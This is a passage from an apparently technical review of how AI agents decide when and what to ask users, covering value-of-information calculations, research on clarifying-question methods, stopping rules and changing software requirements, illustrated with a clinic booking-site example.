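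1. It takes a sample of possible weights from its current belief.
2. For each pair of movements, it predicts how a person with each set of weights would choose.
3. It calculates the information gain of each pair and shows the person the pair with the highest.
4. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule and returns to the first step.

The clinic example shows why the second term matters. If the manager answers with 80% accuracy, the gain is 0.99 − 0.72 = 0.27 bits. At 55% accuracy, it is 1.000 − 0.993 = 0.007 bits. The agent is about equally unsure what the manager will say in both cases, so nearly all the difference comes from how reliably the manager can answer.

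The predictions in the second step come from an answer model in which people usually, but not always, choose the movement with the higher reward. If the two rewards are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the person picks the first with this probability:

P(first) = exp(*R*₁) ÷ (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

The person picks the first movement 52% of the time when its reward is higher by 0.1, and 95% of the time when it is higher by 3. The robot can therefore calculate how hard a question is before asking it, but only as accurately as this formula describes the person.

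Bıyık and colleagues tested the method with 15 people in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people using a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used comparisons of movements rather than written questions, and its baseline had a known flaw. But it showed that a robot could ask easier questions without a separate rule for easiness, because information gain already accounts for the person's uncertainty.

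In simulations, the researchers also let people answer "about equal", which reduced wrong answers. An agent that asks in words can also invite people to say they don't know. Suppose the manager knows the answer 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, with an even chance of being right. The manager is then right 80% of the time, so the question is worth 16. If the manager says "I don't know" instead of guessing, the question is worth 0.6 × 32 = 19.2. The information gain more than doubles, from 0.27 to 0.58 bits, but the value rises by only a fifth.

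### Questions that split the possible solutions

A robot can score thousands of pairs of movements because it has a formula for the reward. A language model asked to write a program or build a website has no such formula and no complete list of possible results. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, had the model produce a sample of solutions and used the sample as its hypothesis set. Their example is the request "Write a function to search for an item in a list". One program might return the item's position and another only whether the item is there, and programs can also differ in what they do when the item occurs twice. The method repeats these steps:

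1. The model writes several solutions that fit everything the user has said so far.
2. It proposes several questions.
3. It works out how each solution would answer each question.
4. It asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly, and treats the user's answer as a new requirement.

If the clinic's agent sketched 20 different sites, it might find that half of them require patients to register before booking. Asking the manager "Should patients register first?" would then yield 1 bit of information, the most a yes-or-no question can. If only one of the 20 took payments, asking about payment would yield 0.29 bits on average. A question with more possible answers can yield more, but in the extreme case the agent would show the manager all 20 sketches, which would leave the manager to do the agent's thinking.

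Kobalczyk and colleagues first tested the method on a guessing game in which one language model had ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, and a second model answered them. Choosing the question that split a sample of 20 animals most evenly worked better than letting the first model choose a question itself. Treating the sampled animals as equally likely also worked better than weighting them by the model's own probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities were a poor guide to the answer.

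The other test used 48 programming problems from each of two benchmarks. The model asked about test cases, either whether a certain input should give a certain output or, as an open question, what the output should be. The researchers got the answers by running a correct program. After four questions, models wrote correct programs more often if they had chosen the questions by how well each one split the solutions. The model could learn more from open questions than from yes-or-no ones. The method helped the stronger models less, which were better at choosing questions without it. All of these models are now old, and the strongest were GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B.

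The method assumes that every answer is correct. This removes the second term of the formula that Bıyık and colleagues used, because someone who always answers correctly has no uncertainty. The best question is then the one whose answer the agent is least able to predict. An agent that sampled speeds between 0 and 10 metres per second would again ask about 4.9 and 5.1. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes answer wrongly or say they don't know, but they treat this as random noise and leave it out. This is harmless when a correct program supplies the answers. When a clinic manager supplies them, the agent could sensibly discard the confusing questions first and then look for an even split among the rest.

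A question can also split the sketches evenly without being important. If half of the 20 sketches were green, a question about colour would score as highly as the one about registration.

### Questions about what the person left out

The manager's first description may suggest what to ask about. If it covers reminders in detail but hardly mentions how patients log in, the agent should distrust whatever it has inferred about logging in. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this idea to robots that learn from demonstrations.

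Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may take care to avoid a laptop but forget to keep the mug away from people. A standard method would infer that the person hardly cares how close the mug comes to people, and the robot would use its first questions to correct that mistake. Merker and colleagues use an earlier technique to sort the features into those the person taught well, those they taught poorly and those irrelevant to the task. Before asking anything, the robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, drops what it inferred about people, and assumes that an apple on the table probably doesn't matter. Nearly all its remaining uncertainty is about people, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it picks movements that differ in how close they come to a person.

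The robot also tells the person what to focus on. For example, it says that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to people and asks the person to concentrate on that. This directs attention to a topic without suggesting an answer, so it is safer than the leading questions in the previous section.

In simulation, editing the belief improved the learned behaviour by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. The researchers then tested both parts with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks under each of four conditions. Editing the belief and giving the explanation each helped significantly, and they helped more together. People found the questions easier with an explanation, though they did not significantly prefer having one. But the researchers had told participants what the robot should care about, and had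 told the robot which features the demonstrations covered poorly. The study therefore tested the questions, but not whether the robot can identify those features itself or whether people know what they want.

Directing attention also has a drawback. In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. The simulated person was attending only to that feature, so the answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. One participant similarly complained of not being "sure how much to prioritize" the feature. At the clinic, a manager who thinks only about logging in might choose the most secure method, and the agent would not learn whether the manager would accept it if it made booking slower. A later question should ask about that trade-off.

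### Questions that matter and that users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which missing details most harm an AI agent's work. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that users reported on GitHub, with tests that show whether a fix works. From 112 reports that experts had judged badly underspecified, they identified six kinds of missing detail, such as error messages, the behaviour the user expected and the steps that reproduce the fault. They then had GPT-5 rewrite each of the 500 reports three times, leaving out different kinds of detail.

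A coding agent's success rate on a sample of 700 rewritten reports fell from 43.8% with the full details to 23.7% without them. To estimate how much each kind of detail mattered, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a model to predict success from the kinds of detail present. They then calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging what each input adds across different combinations. Error information had the highest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098). Expected behaviour scored 0.057. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the ranking is tentative.

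The paper's table and text disagree about how often these details are missing. In the table, error information is missing from 65% of the badly underspecified reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but the text swaps the two figures. This matters because Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the details users most often omit are not the ones that matter most. If the table is right, users most often omit error information, which is also the detail most strongly associated with success.

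They next looked at which questions users could answer, counting a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to request something specific the user could see or do, such as sharing an error log or running a command. "What is the middleware execution order?" was unanswerable because it concerns the program's internals. Similarly, the clinic manager could forward last month's telephone log but probably could not say how the records software checks a patient's identity.

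Success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share that users could answer declined. This is a correlation, and difficult reports may have prompted more questions. But useless answers also add to what the coding agent has to read, which could distract it.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters whose only job is to ask questions. It first learned from 3,000 examples and then practised on 1,000 more reports, where its reward was the average of four scores:

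- *non-redundancy*: the share of questions that the report had not already answered;
- *diversity*: the share that were not near-copies of one another or of questions about other reports;
- *answerability*: the share that the full report could answer;
- *relevance*: the average weight of the details requested, with weights based on the Shapley values.

The model had to pass each score in turn to earn credit for the next. Otherwise it could have raised its answerability by asking for facts that the user had already given. Training shifted its questions towards error information:

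| Kind of detail | Weight | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the fault | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

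For one report about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", an internal detail of the typesetting program that few users would know about. The researchers then compared the models on 250 shortened reports, with the same coding agent doing the repairs:

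| What the coding agent received | Problems solved | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened report only | 22.4% | 0 |
| Answers to GPT-5 nano's questions | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Answers to CLARITI's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered three quarters of the performance lost to missing details. It solved only three more of the 250 problems than GPT-5 but asked 41% fewer questions, so the main result is the reduction in questions.

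The relevance and answerability scores used in training both seemed to matter. Success fell to 32.0% without the relevance score and to 24.4% without the answerability score, which is hardly better than asking nothing. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm. But the model trained without the answerability score still had an average answerability of 0.341, compared with 0.373 for CLARITI, and that difference seems too small to explain a 12-point drop in success. Even CLARITI's average is low, since a score of 1 would mean that users could answer every question.

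GPT-5 played the user in all these tests and took its answers from the full report. A real user might know more than they wrote in the report, or might have forgotten what it contains. The model also asked all its questions at once, so it could not follow up on an answer.

The weights are averages over many reports, but the value of information depends on each request. An agent trained in this way on clinic websites might learn that questions about logging in are usually useful, and ask them even at a clinic where the answer would change nothing. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether language models can identify the facts that matter to a particular task. In 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling vehicles or staff, a simulated colleague knew facts that the agent's records lacked. A mathematical solver determined which facts changed the best plan,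 and the researchers paired many of these with similar facts that did not. In one task, the plan had to change because vehicle 1 was due back at 10:00, but vehicle 2 being due back at 10:40 did not affect the best plan.

The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the facts that only looked relevant. This small difference disappeared on the large tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per large task, more than it asked on smaller tasks, but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. The other two were fast "Flash" models, so stronger ones may choose better. But the ability to write a good question evidently does not ensure that a language model works out how useful the question is.

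Choosing a useful question is hard partly because a fact can affect the result without affecting the decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the profit but left the best recipe unchanged, so there was no reason to ask about it. The value of one answer can also depend on others. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference on its own, but it changed the best plan once the agent knew the other facts.

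An agent that looks only one question ahead, as REVOIR does, can therefore underrate a question that is useful only in combination with others. This can also happen at the clinic when answers are unreliable. If the manager and a receptionist are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, one answer is worth 0. Two answers are worth 3.84, because if both named existing patients, the agent would switch to a site for them. That is less than the 10 it costs to ask twice, but asking both would be worthwhile if each question cost 1.

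### What the calculations take for granted

All these methods need a list of possibilities and a prediction of how people will answer, and they get them in different ways:

| Method | Hypothesis set | Answer model |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Candidate goals, such as diseases or product features | A language model's predictions, with a fixed set of possible answers |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Five meanings that a language model proposes and revises | A language model playing the user |
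| Bıyık and colleagues | Weights on features that the designers chose | People usually pick the better option, and slip more often when the options are close |
| Kobalczyk and colleagues | Solutions that the model happens to write | Every answer is true |
| Merker and colleagues | Weights on a given list of features | As in the 2019 study, but people attend only to the features the robot names |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Six kinds of missing detail | Users know what the full report contains |

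None of the formulas gives a question credit for uncovering a goal outside the hypothesis set, such as a site for referring doctors. If all 20 of the agent's sketches are for patients, "Who will use the site?" scores zero because it doesn't distinguish between them. Producing more varied sketches helps. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that telling the model to make its sample "diverse and representative" increased the variety.

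Asking can leave an agent worse off if it misjudges how reliable the answers are. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, before any deduction for asking, an ideal agent never expects to do worse by getting an answer, because it can always ignore what it hears. The proof assumes that the agent has an accurate model of the answers. Suppose the agent believes that the manager is right 80% of the time when the true figure is 55%. It expects 84, builds whatever the manager names, and gets 0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 20 = 64 on average. That is 4 less than if it had built at once, and 9 less after the deduction for asking. An agent that assumes 55% when the true figure is 80% never asks, and misses an average gain of 11 after the deduction.

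The agent doesn't need an exact figure to avoid either mistake. If it follows the manager's answer, asking is worthwhile whenever the manager is right more than about 66% of the time, provided that the errors are random and don't favour the agent's own guess. Most managers should easily be right that often on a simple question such as who the site is for. The agent would do better to ask someone else how the records software identifies patients.

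## When to ask and when to stop

The agent could ask the manager who the site is for before it builds anything, or when the site is half finished. Software engineers have long taught that waiting is expensive, but the evidence for this is weaker than many people assume.

### What a late correction costs

Barry Boehm published the best-known figures on the cost of correcting requirements errors in 1976 and again in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). They describe large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. In one later summary, correcting an error costs 5 times as much during design, 10 times as much during coding and 50 times as much during testing as it does while the team is still writing requirements. *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001) cites an estimate by Boehm and Philip Papaccio that the cost could be 50 to 200 times as high once the software is in use. The usual explanation is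 that a late correction forces rework of everything built on the requirement.

Boehm's own data showed a flatter curve for small projects. When Boehm and Victor Basili put the claim first in their *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* in 2001, they added the word "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5 to 1 than to 100 to 1.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced citations for the claim and found that nearly all led back to Boehm's book or to work related to it. One NASA report listed nine sets of figures as study results, but only Boehm's came from real project data, and four were made-up examples.

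They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, most of which lasted a few months at most and had about six developers. The developers had logged when each error entered the project, when they removed it and how many minutes the work took. For errors in the requirements, the times were as follows:

| Stage at which the team fixed the error | Median time | Time exceeded by the slowest tenth |
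|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Design inspection | 9 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Testing of single components | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Testing of components together | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Testing of the whole system | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The times varied so much within each stage that the data are much stronger evidence against a fiftyfold increase than against a twofold or threefold one.

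The projects were also favourable cases. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews and trained coaches, and two of the researchers worked for the organisation that had developed it. The logs end before delivery, so they can't be used to test the claim that errors become a hundred times more expensive to fix once customers have the software. They also record individual defects, so a larger mistake, such as building a site for the wrong people, would probably not appear in them as a 33-minute repair.

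The loss from a late correction therefore probably depends on how much work relies on the mistake and how easily the team can redo it. Suppose the clinic's agent starts building for new patients and asks the manager partway through. As before, the manager wants a site for existing patients with probability 0.4, the right site is worth 100, and asking subtracts 5. If redoing the whole site would subtract 20, then asking at the start yields 95 on average, asking halfway yields 95 − 0.4 × 10 = 91, and asking at the end yields 95 − 0.4 × 20 = 87. Never asking yields 68, so even asking at the end is better than never asking unless redoing the site would subtract more than 67.5. This assumes that the agent redoes the work when it learns that it guessed wrong.

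### Answers that arrive during the work

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI agents benefit from an answer at different points in a task. It used 84 incomplete requests from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which were made by removing details from complete ones. Some requests lacked part of the goal, such as the format of the result. Others lacked a constraint, some background, or an input such as the location of the data.

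The agents could not ask questions in this experiment. Instead, the researchers sent them the missing detail in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model needed when it had the complete request. The experiment took 6,048 runs with four models, all since superseded: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The score is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

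| Tasks and missing detail | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks with online tools (MCP-Atlas), goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| The same, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro), goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| The same, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
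| Office work (TheAgentCompany), goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

On the short tasks, learning the goal at 10% was almost as good as having it from the start, and learning it at 70% was no better than never learning it. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that a missing goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the task and that the score drops to the baseline. But the score at 30% was still 0.50, so about a quarter of the gain remained. In a separate test on requests that agents could not fulfil without the missing detail, a goal still helped significantly at 30%. The samples are small, however. The first row rests on 18 combinations of task and model. Of these, 14 succeeded with an answer at 10%, nine at 30% and seven at 70%. The drop from 14 to nine is more informative than the later drop.

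Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying a missing input remains useful for longer than supplying a missing goal, until about halfway through the task. The benefit of supplying inputs does fall more gently, but it was smaller to begin with. On the short tasks, an input supplied at 10% added 0.13 to the score and one supplied at 30% or 50% added 0.03, so about a quarter of the gain was left at 30%, as with goals. The researchers' examples are better evidence for the difference. When a request did not say which table held the customer records, agents eventually found it by searching the database. When a request did not say that the result should be a CSV file, agents chose JSON and could not have discovered the mistake from the data. By the halfway point, two of three models had to discard three to five actions to change course.

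Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound. Let *C*(*t*) be the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing detail. Then:

value of an answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

The bound assumes that the agent cannot undo those actions. This may be why the software repairs turned out so differently. Code is easy to rewrite, and an agent that learned the goal 90% of the way through still kept two thirds of the gain from a complete request. That result contradicts the abstract's claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. However, some repairs took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment in those cases, which makes the curve look flatter than it should. The office tasks were so hard that agents usually failed even with complete requests, and when they learned the goal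 made no clear difference.

In another 300 sessions, all on office tasks, agents could decide whether to ask. Their instructions warned that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for it. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 52%. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first question 50% of the way through, and GPT-5.2 asked its first 43% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues call this severely late for questions about goals, but their evidence that agents need goals early comes mainly from the short tasks. On the office tasks, an earlier answer about the goal would not have helped measurably.

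Pu and colleagues had a language model classify what went wrong when agents asked questions. It flagged timing errors in at most 4% of the runs with questions. It much more often flagged questions that were badly worded or about the wrong thing, so an agent that asks early also needs to choose and word its questions well.

For the clinic, the agent should ask about purpose before the first design decision and leave until later any questions it might be able to answer itself, such as which software holds the patient records.

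### Search, ask or keep working

The manager may already have written down who the site is for, perhaps in an old email. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study an agent that can search the records for a missing detail, ask a person, or get on with work that does not depend on it. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

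*q*(*k*) = *p* × α × (1 − α)^*k* ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* × (1 − α)^*k*)

This is Bayes' rule again. Each failure makes it less likely that the answer is in the records at all. Suppose that *p* is 0.6 and α is 0.5. If asking the manager subtracts 5, a successful search saves 5, so the average saving from one more search is 5 × *q*(*k*):

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the records contain the answer | Chance that the next search succeeds | Average saving at the clinic |
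|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

If each search carries a penalty of 1, the agent should search up to twice and then ask if it still needs to. Its average total penalty is 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.55 × 5 = 4.45, compared with 5 for asking at once.

Wang and colleagues' model also includes the time the agent spends waiting. The person is available in each period with probability *a*. A delay of one period costs *w*, a search costs *c*, sending a question costs κ for the interruption, and getting an answer costs η for the person's time. They prove that an agent with no other work left needs to count only its failed searches. It searches until the count reaches a threshold and then sends its question. After that, whenever the person is unavailable, it keeps searching as long as:

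*q*(*k*) × (η + *w* ÷ *a*) > *c*

The left side is what another search saves on average. The search succeeds with probability *q*(*k*), in which case the person doesn't have to answer and the agent avoids an average wait of 1 ÷ *a* periods. If *w* = 1, η = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, each success saves 3, and the agent should keep searching until it has failed five times.

The number of failures the agent should allow before asking depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. With the same figures, it should ask at once if the penalty is up to 1.5, after one failure if it is 3, after three if it is 8 and after six if it is 60. In the last case, the agent searches longer before asking than it would after asking, because a successful search can avoid the interruption only if the agent hasn't asked yet.

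Wang and colleagues show that an agent should sometimes ask sooner when it has other work to do. If it has nothing else to do, it loses time while it waits for a reply, so it may as well look for the answer first. But if it still has to connect the booking site to the records software, it can do that while it waits for the manager's reply, whereas searching would delay that work. In one of their examples, adding a single unit of such work changes the best first move from searching to asking and raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75.

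Letting agents withdraw a question after finding the answer themselves can have a similar effect. In the same example, it lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but again raises the chance that the person has to answer, from 0.5 to 0.75, because the agent can still search after asking. Asking few questions, as CLARITI does, is therefore not enough to show that an agent uses a person's time well.

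### Several agents and one person

A manager who has delegated several tasks may have several questions waiting. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on how urgent a question's task is and how likely the agent is to find the answer itself will always put the questions in the best order, because the right order can depend on which other tasks are waiting.

In their example, one agent has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. A second has a less urgent task and a 10% chance. If these are the only two, the person should answer the urgent question first. If there is also a third agent, whose task is the least urgent but whose answer only the person knows, the person should start with the second agent. This is because the urgent agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free to help the third.

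Calculating the best plan exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues solve the problem only for each task alone and for each pair. They define the pairwise price of shared attention as a pair's loss when the two tasks share a person minus their loss when each has its own. Suppose two agents can do nothing but wait for a person who is available half the time, and each period of delay adds 4 to the first agent's loss and 1 to the second's. The person should answer the first agent first, so the second waits two extra periods on average, and the price is 2. The method adds these prices to the losses from the separate tasks and picks the plan with the lowest total.

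Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's cost was 0.07% above the best possible on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its average cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, and 29% lower than that of having each agent finish its other work, search once and then ask. Much of that advantage comes from deciding well about each task on its own, since a version that ignored that the agents share one person cost only 1.1% more on average. Accounting for the sharing mattered more with many tasks, and reduced the cost by 12% with 48 tasks.

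Wang and colleagues also ran the method with real agents, using GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver by a deadline nobody had told it. It could search packets of documents that contained outdated and irrelevant deadlines, or ask a scripted person. The agents made no mistakes in 640 choices, partly because the researchers had written the documents so that the right deadline was recognisable. The method had the lowest average cost in three of the four settings and tied for lowest in the fourth. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, it saved 11% compared with ignoring the shared person, but there were only ten sets of tasks and the saving varied widely between them.

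This model assumes that every answer and every record found is correct and that the agent never acts on a guess, which limits how far it applies to the clinic's agent. That agent might read in an old email that the site is for new patients, although the manager has since changed the plan. Building the wrong site loses 80. If one such email in ten is out of date, relying on one loses 8 on average, more than the 5 lost by asking. For this decision, the agent should accept a record without checking only if the chance that it is wrong is below 5 ÷ 80, or about 6%. For a choice of colour, the agent can accept almost any record without checking, because a mistake loses only 1.

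### A user who does not want to be disturbed

Agents seldom know what an interruption costs. Pu and colleagues tested whether a description of the user would change how often an agent asks. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 100 incomplete requests from MCP-Atlas, three times each, and added one of three notes to its instructions. The first said that the user was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer questions, and told it not to guess. The second said that the user was working on other things but available. The third described a busy executive, to be interrupted only if the agent would otherwise get a fact wrong, and told the agent to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. Without any questions, the agent completed 39.3% of the steps that the graders checked. Asking raised this figure as follows:

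| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |

With the busy executive, the agent asked fewer than half as many questions as with the waiting user and kept about two thirds of the gain. Extra questions had diminishing returns. Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, but going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3. The agent also asked more when the missing detail mattered more, averaging 0.99 questions per run when the detail was critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the detail was harmless and the user was busy.

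These results show that the model follows instructions about asking, which is easier than judging whether a question is worth the user's time. The notes told it when to ask, and a clinic manager is unlikely to write one. The lost points also matter, because an agent that guesses the purpose of the site to save a busy manager a minute has misjudged which details are minor. A note for the clinic could therefore list the few subjects the agent must always ask about, such as who the site is for.

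### How people decide that they have asked enough

After the first few answers, the agent has to decide whether anything important is still missing. When time and money do not settle the matter for them, analysts use some stopping rule, a test by which a questioner decides that enough has been asked. Pitts and Browne (1998), in *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination*, described four of these rules, and Gerhart and Windsor (2017), in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, list a fifth that later research added:

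| Rule | The person stops when | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Mental list | Every item on a list has an answer | The analyst has covered bookings, changes, cancellations and payment |
| Magnitude threshold | The total feels sufficient | Two pages of notes seem like plenty |
| Difference threshold | The latest answer added little | The manager has started to repeat earlier points |
| Representational stability | The overall picture has stopped changing | The last few answers have not altered the sketch of the site |
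| Single criterion | One decisive point is settled | The analyst knows who the site is for |

Pitts and Browne studied the 54 professional analysts described earlier, who gathered requirements for an online grocery shop from a user who read prepared answers from cards. They identified each analyst's stopping rule from a questionnaire and recordings of the analyst thinking aloud. Experience influenced which rules the analysts applied, and some rules led to more requirements, and more complete ones, than others.

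The 1998 paper's abstract states that analysts stopped too early, but the paper has no figures to support this because the analysis was not yet finished, according to its results section. Pitts and Browne cite earlier research in which people gathering information for other kinds of decision stopped too soon. The 54 analysts' second interviews, with prompts, also suggest that analysts stopped too early. If better prompts could still draw out more requirements, the analysts had stopped before the user ran out of things to say.

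Which stopping rule people use seems to depend on how familiar the task is. Gerhart and Windsor repeated a 2007 experiment in which students searched online for a television, a job and a map of an obscure battlefield, then explained why they had stopped. Of 124 students, 54% used a mental list for the television and 50% for the job. For the map, only 6% did, and 57% stopped when they felt they had enough information. The 2007 figures were similar. The three people who classified the explanations often disagreed at first, and searching a website is different from questioning a manager. But like most of the students searching for the map, an analyst who is new to clinics probably has no list to work through and has to rely on a feeling of having enough.

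The theory of value of information gives a different test, which is to stop when no remaining question is worth the effort of asking. The difference threshold is similar, but it judges by the last answer. An analyst who stops after a dull answer about opening hours assumes the next will be dull too, although a question about who makes the bookings might have brought up the referring doctors. Only 6% of the searches in Gerhart and Windsor's study ended by this rule. An agent can instead estimate what each possible question would add, but that estimate depends on the agent's own beliefs, whereas a fixed list does not.

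### Certain and wrong

When an agent is certain of the goal, it assigns every further question a value of zero, because no answer could change the design. This is a good reason to stop asking only if the agent's answer model is accurate and its hypothesis set is complete, since the agent calculates its certainty from both.

In the earlier answer model, one answer in ten is wrong, so hearing "new patients" raises the agent's probability for that goal from 0.6 to 0.93. If the agent treats the replies as independent, hearing the same answer again raises the probability to 0.99. An agent that stops asking at 0.99 would then start building. But a manager who is thinking of last week's complaints will give the same wrong answer twice, so the second reply adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.93. The risk of building the wrong site is about 7%, more than eight times the agent's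 estimate.

Failing to consider a possible goal is worse. In the earlier example, the probability was 0.42 that the site was for new patients and 0.30 that it was for referring doctors, whom the agent had not considered. Suppose a manager who wants the site for doctors picks at random when asked to choose between new and existing patients. After hearing "new patients", an agent that trusts the manager completely is 100% certain that the site is for them, but it is right only 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.15) = 74% of the time. Repeating the question would not expose the mistake if the manager stuck to the same answer, and asking about colours or reminders would not bring up the doctors either. The agent's calculation would show no remaining uncertainty, and the agent would report that.

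Language models seldom calculate such probabilities explicitly, but they too can fail to notice that information is missing. Pu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks whose details they had obscured in different ways. The model succeeded on 29.6% of the tasks when they deleted a detail, but on only 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". They suggest that vague phrases often lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a deletion may let them notice that something is missing. A manager's request for a site "for our patients" is vague in the same way.

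The agent can protect itself by keeping some probability for a goal it has not thought of and not letting answers to closed questions reduce that probability to zero. An open question that would reveal the missing goal adds 80 if there is one, and asking subtracts 5, so the question is worthwhile if the agent thinks there is more than a one in 16 chance that its list is incomplete. The agent can also make some checks compulsory, however certain it is, such as going through a fixed list of subjects before it starts to build and having the manager try a booking as each kind of user before the site goes online.

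## Goals that change during the work

An agent can ask a good question, get a true answer and still build the wrong site, because the clinic manager may want something else by the time the site is ready. Requirements volatility is the rate at which people add, drop or change requirements during a project.

### How much requirements change

The best-known estimates of how fast requirements grow during a project come from Capers Jones, whose company sold consulting and software for planning projects. In a 1996 magazine column, Jones put the average at about 1% a month. At that rate, almost a third of the features in a three-year project could be afterthoughts. In *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering*, Jones (2011) gave a range from under 1% to over 4% a month. He measured projects in function points, which count what a program does for its users, so his rates describe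 growth in size.

The column gives no data to support its average. The 2011 article calls its rates "measured", but its tables contain hypothetical figures from Jones's own prediction tool. The article's figures also differ from one another. A system that starts at 10,000 function points gains 2,000 in one deliberately simplified table, 2,687 in another and 3,000 in the text.

Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell (2004), in *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle*, counted changes in a real project instead:

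volatility = (requirements added + dropped + altered in a period) ÷ total number of requirements

A study followed one release of a large software product for 16 months. Of 78 change requests, 42 concerned requirements. Requirements volatility peaked at 16.85% in May 2002, when reviews of the specification were ending, and fell to zero by November. The researchers report an overall rate of 6%, which looks more like a monthly average than the share of requirements that ever changed, since their eight monthly figures average about 5% and add up to about 41%. The formula also gives every change the same weight, although three of the requests only clarified wording.

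For *A Study of the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Software Project Performance*, Zowghi and Nurmuliani (2002) wrote to 430 Australian companies and got 52 usable replies, each describing a recent project from memory. Projects with more volatile requirements were less likely to finish on time (a correlation of −0.41) or on budget (−0.31). But three of the five survey items used to score volatility concerned differences between stakeholders, not change over time. People may also remember more upheaval in projects that went badly.

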